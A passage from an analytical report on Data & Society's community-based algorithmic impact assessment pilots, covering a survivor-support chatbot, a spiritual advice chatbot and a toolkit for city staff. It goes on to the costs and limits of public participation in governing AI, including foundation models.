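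The fictional characters let survivors draw on what they knew without presenting it as their own story. The lab says this preserved psychological safety, though it reports no measure of how participants felt afterwards. Developers can also use the scenarios to test a chatbot. If participants agree on what T should hear when she asks about a protection order, a developer can ask each new version the same question.

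Many of the problems concerned where and how a survivor would use Zuzi. An abuser might monitor her phone, delete her conversations, or notice that she was using the phone more. Families often share devices. Zuzi told users not to give personal details, then asked for their location so that it could recommend services. Zuzi also suggested talking to someone they trusted, which participants found condescending because some survivors depend on their abuser for money or have nobody to trust.

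The conversation itself also had problems. Zuzi sometimes repeated itself or missed the point, and it handled local slang and differences between legal systems poorly. One participant felt judged and retraumatised by probing questions that resembled a police interrogation. Others found "How can I help?" too blunt for someone in a crisis and preferred "What's on your mind?" Some doubted that survivors would feel safe with a chatbot at all.

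Participants also saw benefits. Some thought Zuzi could give survivors immediate support and basic legal guidance without making them relive what had happened, particularly in rural areas with few lawyers or counsellors. One description of its tone was "like an older sister with legal knowledge", which is hard to reconcile with the comparison to an interrogation. The group was too small to tell which reaction would be more common, but both are possible, which is useful to know before launch.

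The lab did not consult some of the people most at risk, including rural survivors outside Kwanele's network and children, although many of the scenarios involved children in crisis. It held both workshops in English, even though participants pointed to Zuzi's trouble with other languages.

Kwanele mostly wanted feedback that its developers could use to improve the model. It agreed to make replies easier to read, update its definitions of abuse and consent, and review how Zuzi handled questions about particular regions. It also discussed making location optional. But it made no formal changes during the assessment.

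Kwanele has since renamed itself Gender Rights in Tech. Its founder, Leonora Tima, said the workshops had helped it keep to high standards, and that trustworthy AI would take "time, research, and many mistakes". Her remark leaves open whether survivors should bear the consequences of those mistakes. Kwanele also told the lab that the feedback had shaped its plans for later versions, including retraining the model. The lab offers no evidence that later versions gave survivors better answers.

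### A spiritual chatbot in San Francisco

The third partner was a company, owned by a private equity firm, that connects customers with psychics and life coaches. Its chatbot, Zenith, had several personas and offered tarot readings, astrology, relationship advice and help with stress. Data & Society's *Pilot 3 Case Report* (2025) describes two online workshops with 28 undergraduates at a private university in San Francisco. Most were media studies majors taking a class on digital cultures. They were close in age to the company's target users but had probably spent more time than most thinking critically about technology.

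The lab used what it calls community red-teaming, in which likely users try to find a system's weaknesses. In the first workshop, a facilitator shared a screen and typed in questions the students suggested. The company then added more personas, and in the second workshop students tested them alone or in small groups.

The students worried about what the company would do with their private conversations and whether Zenith would respond safely to someone who mentioned self-harm or abuse. They also thought people might come to depend on it instead of friends or professionals. Even so, they remained open to using the chatbot for spiritual guidance, and they often felt more comfortable telling it private things than telling a stranger, partly because they were used to ChatGPT. That comfort makes the privacy risk more serious, since people who feel at ease are likely to disclose more.

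The company treated the workshops mainly as free user testing and worked on the personas. It had heard that people might become dependent on Zenith, but it still went on with a plan to let users unlock new personas over time so that they would keep coming back, and the lab had no power to object.

Zenith's product manager still found the assessment useful. They said that management had dismissed common-sense safeguards in pursuit of quick returns, and that the researchers' record of the consequences gave them leverage in internal arguments. The case report gives no example of the product manager winning such an argument. The lab also never consulted the psychics on the company's other platforms, whose work the chatbot might replace.

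### From impact assessment to impact engagement

In September 2024 the lab announced that it had come to think of its work as "impact engagement" rather than impact assessment. Data & Society said the main reason was the time it took to build relationships with partners and communities. Almost every pilot had lasted much longer than planned. The staff argued that communities should have a continuing say in technologies that affect them, so one or two workshops were not enough, even if developers followed the recommendations.

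The work had also been disorderly. Some of the partners' staff lost their jobs, and others hurried because their contracts were about to end. One product changed so much twenty minutes before the first workshop that the researchers had to rearrange the workshop in a rush. An assessment assumes that the system will stay roughly the same while people examine it and that somebody will still be there to receive the findings, but the lab could not count on either.

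The staff worried that taking part would give harmful systems a stamp of approval. But some partners said an outsider's presence let them slow down or reject a project. To help decide which partnerships were worth the risk, the lab wrote a template for discussing who held power and who would make the decisions.

The new name describes the pilots more accurately, but it also makes success easier to claim. A lasting relationship can look like an achievement even if the developer changes nothing, whereas the 2021 report called for a forum that could demand changes. The lab's case reports and the October 2025 article still call the pilots algorithmic impact assessments.

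### Would an audit have missed these risks?

Data & Society's Algorithmic Impact Methods Lab says on its page about the pilots that participants in all three found risks that "technical audits alone would miss". Its examples are the criminalisation of homelessness, the retraumatisation of survivors, and dependency on wellness chatbots. The case reports on Zuzi and Zenith describe no audit for comparison, so the claim is a prediction about what auditors would have found.

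San José offers a partial comparison, because city staff checked the companies' results against the footage. They found that the software rarely recognised lived-in vehicles, which residents could not have discovered through discussion. Residents feared what the city would do with correct results, which an accuracy test cannot measure. But homeless advocates told reporters that they feared sweeps and impounded vehicles, so this risk, too, could be found without an AIMLab workshop.

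The prediction is also convincing for some of the findings on Zuzi. An auditor who examines only the chatbot's replies will not learn that an abuser may be reading them over the user's shoulder. The prediction is less convincing for contradictory privacy messages or poor responses to self-harm, since an auditor could find both by typing in the right questions. The workshops may be most useful as a way for auditors to learn which questions to type.

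A fair test would have auditors and a community group review the same system separately, then compare the problems each one lists. Someone would also have to follow the system in use to see which problems occurred, because a long list may not be accurate. The lab took neither step. It had set out in 2023 to show that people could measure the effects of algorithmic systems, but the pilots collected concerns that someone might measure later.

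Data & Society also says the pilots confirmed that people need no technical expertise to challenge a system's premise. San José supports this modest claim well, but Zuzi is a weaker example because about a quarter of the participants were AI researchers or students.

The lab evaluated its own work, and it has an interest in showing that its methods are useful. That makes its accounts of failure easier to trust, since it had little to gain from reporting that a newspaper influenced San José more than the lab's assessment did, or that the wellness company regarded the lab's workshops as free product testing.

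## The toolkit for government staff and the cost of participation

After the pilots, the lab turned its method into templates that officials can use without a research team. The current edition of Data & Society's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Toolkit* (May 2026) is a short guide that links to an outreach plan, sample emails, slides, scripts, consent forms and worksheets. It is mainly for city staff who are considering or already piloting an AI system, but companies and non-profits can also use it.

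Data & Society made this edition with the GovAI Coalition, a network of public agencies that share policy templates and advice on AI. San José's staff started the coalition because suppliers hesitated to tell them how products handled data, and officials elsewhere had the same trouble, according to the city's *Government AI Coalition* page. About 50 agencies came to the first meeting in November 2023. By April 2026 the coalition had more than 3,000 members in over 900 agencies, as Andrews (2026) reported in *San Jose moves GovAI coalition into non-profit model*. San José chairs the coalition's board and was the lab's first pilot partner, so the coalition's support is not independent.

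The method has barely changed since the earlier version, but the wording and materials have. The core principle of the old introductory guide, Data & Society's *Start Here*, was to evaluate AI with "vulnerable and marginalized people" in mind. The guide compared this to dropped kerbs, which help people with pushchairs as well as wheelchair users. The new guide refers instead to the people most likely to be affected and leaves out the comparison. A phase once called "PR Emergency" is now "Crisis Response". The new edition also drops a 45-minute session on using ChatGPT, adds a template for analysing discussions, and replaces the single report template with a short and a full version.

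The earlier web page also suggested that community organisations could use the materials to assess systems themselves, but the new guide does not mention this. Meg Young, who worked on the pilots, had previously helped make a toolkit whose intended users changed in the opposite direction. *An Algorithmic Equity Toolkit for Technology Audits by Community Advocates and Activists* (Katell, Young and colleagues, 2019) describes how the team first planned it for government employees, until a civil rights organisation persuaded them to design it for activists. Activists can question a system without the agency's consent, whereas the lab's toolkit is useful only if an official decides to use it.

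### From the outreach plan to the report

Staff begin by naming the system and deciding whom to invite. Following the Algorithmic Impact Methods Lab's *Outreach Plan*, they list groups that seldom have a say in the agency's technology decisions. They also look for evidence that this type of technology has worked less well for some people, as computer vision has for wheelchair users. They add any groups that matter locally, then choose at least three from the full list. For each group they look for a partner organisation, ideally one that knows its members directly, employs full-time staff and already works on policy. Recruiting through partners keeps the task manageable but misses people who belong to no organisation, much as the Zuzi workshops missed rural survivors outside Kwanele's network.

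Each group attends two sessions. The first is a 90-minute interactive lecture on AI in general. The second covers the system itself, with a presentation of at least ten minutes and 60 minutes of discussion about people's hopes, concerns and expectations, much like the San José sessions.

Staff then pick out the main questions, concerns and personal experiences, and fill in the report. Data & Society recommends publishing the report and sharing it with the participants. In the sample plan for the second session, Data & Society also describes a third, where participants comment on the analysis, but the May 2026 guide budgets for only two. Agencies should hold the third anyway, because it lets participants correct anything staff have misunderstood.

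### An invented example: a chatbot for benefit claims

Suppose a city wants a chatbot to translate for people claiming housing and medical benefits. It would run on a large language model from an outside supplier. Claimants who speak little English currently wait up to an hour for a telephone interpreter.

Staff find that language models have tended to do worse in languages with less text online, so they worry more about Somali than Spanish. They decide to invite Somali-speaking claimants, older claimants who rarely type, and the interpreters and caseworkers whose jobs would change. They approach a refugee aid group, a centre for older people and the city workers' union.

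In the second session, a claimant asks whether immigration officers could read what she types. A caseworker points out that "household" has a legal meaning on the form, so a literal translation could lead families to list the wrong relatives. Someone asks who would pay if the city later demanded money back because of a mistranslation. Several people say the phone queue is long mainly because the city sends its letters only in English, so people ring to ask what they mean.

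The report would record who took part and in which languages, what they raised, and how the city responded. The city might promise to delete conversations after 30 days, keep the telephone interpreters, and have caseworkers write a glossary of legal terms. The report would also note that the city had not settled who pays for mistranslations, and that translating the letters might do more good than the chatbot. It could not give the chatbot's error rate, which bilingual reviewers would have to measure by checking a sample of answers in each language.

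### Why earlier is better

Staff can use the toolkit in six phases: defining the problem, asking suppliers for information, running a pilot, evaluating the pilot, deployment, and a crisis. Data & Society recommends starting as early as possible. In the invented city, hearing the suggestion about letters in the first phase could save the cost of a chatbot, while hearing it after signing a contract would mostly be embarrassing.

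*Gear Shift*, a Data & Society primer by Young, Fox and colleagues (2025), explains this by describing how governments buy technology. An agency sets a goal, translates it into something software can do, and invites bids. By the time it drafts the invitation, the public can influence details but will struggle to change the goal. Pilots carry a different risk, because they can avoid the privacy and transparency checks that come with a formal purchase. Sarah Fox, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, observed that agencies rush to launch pilots but feel "no rush to end" them.

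The primer draws on a two-day workshop with activists, officials and researchers in October 2024 and on online discussions in early 2025. It collects experiences and arguments, but does not compare projects that consulted early with those that consulted late.

Its main example is the apps that US states use to check on home care workers paid through Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. The apps track workers' locations and limit where they can provide care, so a trip to the grocery shop can delay or reduce a worker's pay. Young and colleagues blame agencies for consulting the public too late. But they report that disability groups, unions and other advocates had warned federal and state agencies of major harms, and that federal guidance did not address them. Earlier consultation would have achieved little unless somebody had been required to respond to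 the warnings.

### What it costs to take part

The toolkit's list of resources includes:

- two 90-minute sessions with each group, in an accessible venue with a screen
- outreach through several channels
- trained interpreters
- gift cards for participants and a fee for the partner organisation
- snacks and childcare
- a contact for later questions from the public
- plenty of preparation time

Data & Society gives no estimate of the total cost. If the hypothetical city invited 12 people from each of its three groups, staff would have to run six sessions, and residents and workers would give a total of 108 hours, not counting travel.

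Oscar Romero, an official at New York City's Civic Engagement Commission, told the *Gear Shift* workshop that "the bar is low" and that even a phone call is better than nothing. That is sensible advice for an agency that would otherwise ask nobody, but it also shows how easily an agency could claim to have consulted people.

Many activists at the workshop objected to the whole idea, arguing that public input gives agencies a "permission structure", a way to look responsive while doing what they had already planned. Much of this objection came from experience with local surveillance laws based on a model bill by the American Civil Liberties Union. More than a dozen large US cities have passed versions of the bill, which require them to seek public input and get the council's approval for surveillance technology. In Los Angeles, activists who wanted to abolish police surveillance found that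 the law made surveillance look legitimate. San Diego switched off its camera-equipped streetlights in 2020 after protests. It then created a surveillance law and a privacy board, and in 2024 it switched the streetlights' cameras back on and added licence plate readers.

Young and colleagues note, however, that advocates in some other cities think the laws have considerably slowed the adoption of new surveillance systems. They do not resolve the disagreement, and they accept that early consultation may be wrong for a technology that is harmful however an agency uses it. The objection is hardest to answer when the agency has already ruled out canceling the project. Staff could at least tell participants before the first session whether the project can be canceled and who would decide.

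Some cities give residents more power than the toolkit does. Long Beach, California, pays residents to define a problem, assess bids and select the supplier. In 1969 Sherry Arnstein ranked forms of participation on a ladder of eight rungs, from manipulation at the bottom to citizen control at the top. The Long Beach scheme would be near the top. The toolkit's sessions fit the third and fourth rungs, informing and consultation, because officials still make every decision.

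### Who would have to act on the report?

The toolkit supplies two of the ten components of an impact assessment, public consultation and a method, and only recommends a third, public access. The agency decides whether to hold an assessment, carries it out, and chooses what to do about the findings. No outside forum can stop the project, and people harmed by the system get a contact for questions but no means of redress. Data & Society warns that without a commitment to act on the risks, assessments may slide "into symbolism".

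A city council could fill part of this gap by refusing to vote on a contract until the agency publishes its report and replies to each concern. The toolkit would also work well alongside a questionnaire like Canada's, which sets out clearly when it must be used but gives little weight to consultation.

The toolkit's premise is that an agency without a large technical team can learn about a system's impacts by talking to the people most likely to feel them. Data & Society states that the process does not quantify the changes a system causes. The lab's outreach plan supports the premise with the example of a health insurance algorithm that used past spending to estimate medical need. The algorithm underestimated how ill Black patients were, because they were sicker than white patients at the same level of spending. The lab thinks patients' groups would probably have raised the right questions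 before launch. They might well have, since people who struggle to get treatment know that low spending does not mean good health. But researchers needed data to measure the error.

There is little evidence yet of how the toolkit works without the lab's help. Data & Society's *Our Impact* credits the institute with helping to bring AI resources to more than 900 public bodies. That figure is about the size of the GovAI Coalition, so it probably counts agencies that could receive the materials. The institute does not name a public body that has used the toolkit and published the result.

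The closest thing is San José's 2025 status report on the pilot that preceded the toolkit. *Gear Shift* cites that report and says feedback from community groups, including sessions in Spanish and Vietnamese, played "a key role" in narrowing the project to road safety. Four months after *Gear Shift* came out, Young and Kneese gave more of the credit to *The Guardian*.

### Local meetings and general-purpose models

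Consultation suits a system that one city controls, such as a camera car. It is harder when the city rents a general model that millions of people use for other things. The invented city could change its chatbot's glossary or how long it keeps conversations, but it would have no say over how the supplier trained the underlying model. The supplier could also make some of the findings out of date by updating the model.

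Two 2024 papers from the lab's reading list address this problem. *Participation versus scale* (Young, Ehsan and colleagues, 2024) identifies three mismatches between commercial AI and community participation. Companies develop systems centrally, while participatory projects spread the work across many places. Companies deal with "calculable" publics, such as a statistical category of users, while communities decide for themselves who belongs. And companies value public input as a means to a better product, while the participatory tradition values having a say for its own sake.

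Young and colleagues do not think these tensions are inevitable. Commercial AI grew because people invested in its infrastructure, and Young and colleagues use case studies to argue that participation needs dedicated investment too. New York's participatory budgeting scheme, which *Gear Shift* describes, supports their point. Every autumn between 9,000 and 12,000 people attend 400 to 500 workshops in 12 languages, and residents later vote on which projects the city will carry out. But those projects are local, so the scheme does not show that the same approach could govern a model used worldwide.

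Suresh, Tseng and colleagues (2024), in *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models*, are more pessimistic about such models. They reviewed how developers and researchers had sought outside input and judged how much power each method gave participants. In the most common method, paid workers compare pairs of answers and developers train the model on their preferences. Anthropic asked about 1,000 US adults to vote on principles for a model, then kept those with wide agreement and dropped the more divisive ones. Other companies invited experts to look for weaknesses. In nearly all of these methods, developers only consulted people or included them in discussions, and kept the final decision for themselves.

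Suresh and colleagues conclude that there is a "participatory ceiling", an inherent limit on how far affected communities can shape a model meant for almost every purpose. One reason is that companies have little incentive to share control, and the other is that general questions make poor use of what people know. A teacher can say a lot about the risks of an AI tutor in her own classroom, but much less about whether a model should value respect over clarity.

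The second reason is the better argument for an inherent limit, because the first describes companies' choices, which a law or a different owner could change. The review also used examples the researchers selected, so it shows what developers had tried by early 2024 but can't establish what is impossible.

They propose adding two layers above the general model, or "foundation". In the "subfloor", organisations in one field, such as healthcare, share data, tests and rules. In the "surface" layer, people affected by a particular use decide whether they want it and on what terms. For example, patient groups could pool recordings of different accents to improve software that transcribes medical appointments, and each hospital's patients and staff could then decide whether to use it. This would save each hospital from repeating the same tests. The paper's three case studies are hypothetical, however,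 and the researchers acknowledge that extra layers could blur who is responsible for harm or let powerful organisations take over. Participation would also still take time from people who may have little to spare.

Members of the GovAI Coalition already share templates, so they could also share the glossaries, test questions and concerns that each city collects. A city considering a benefits chatbot could then start with what Somali-speaking claimants had said elsewhere and ask its own residents only about what was different. Officials would also have a better chance of getting a supplier to change the model itself if the coalition's more than 900 agencies backed them.
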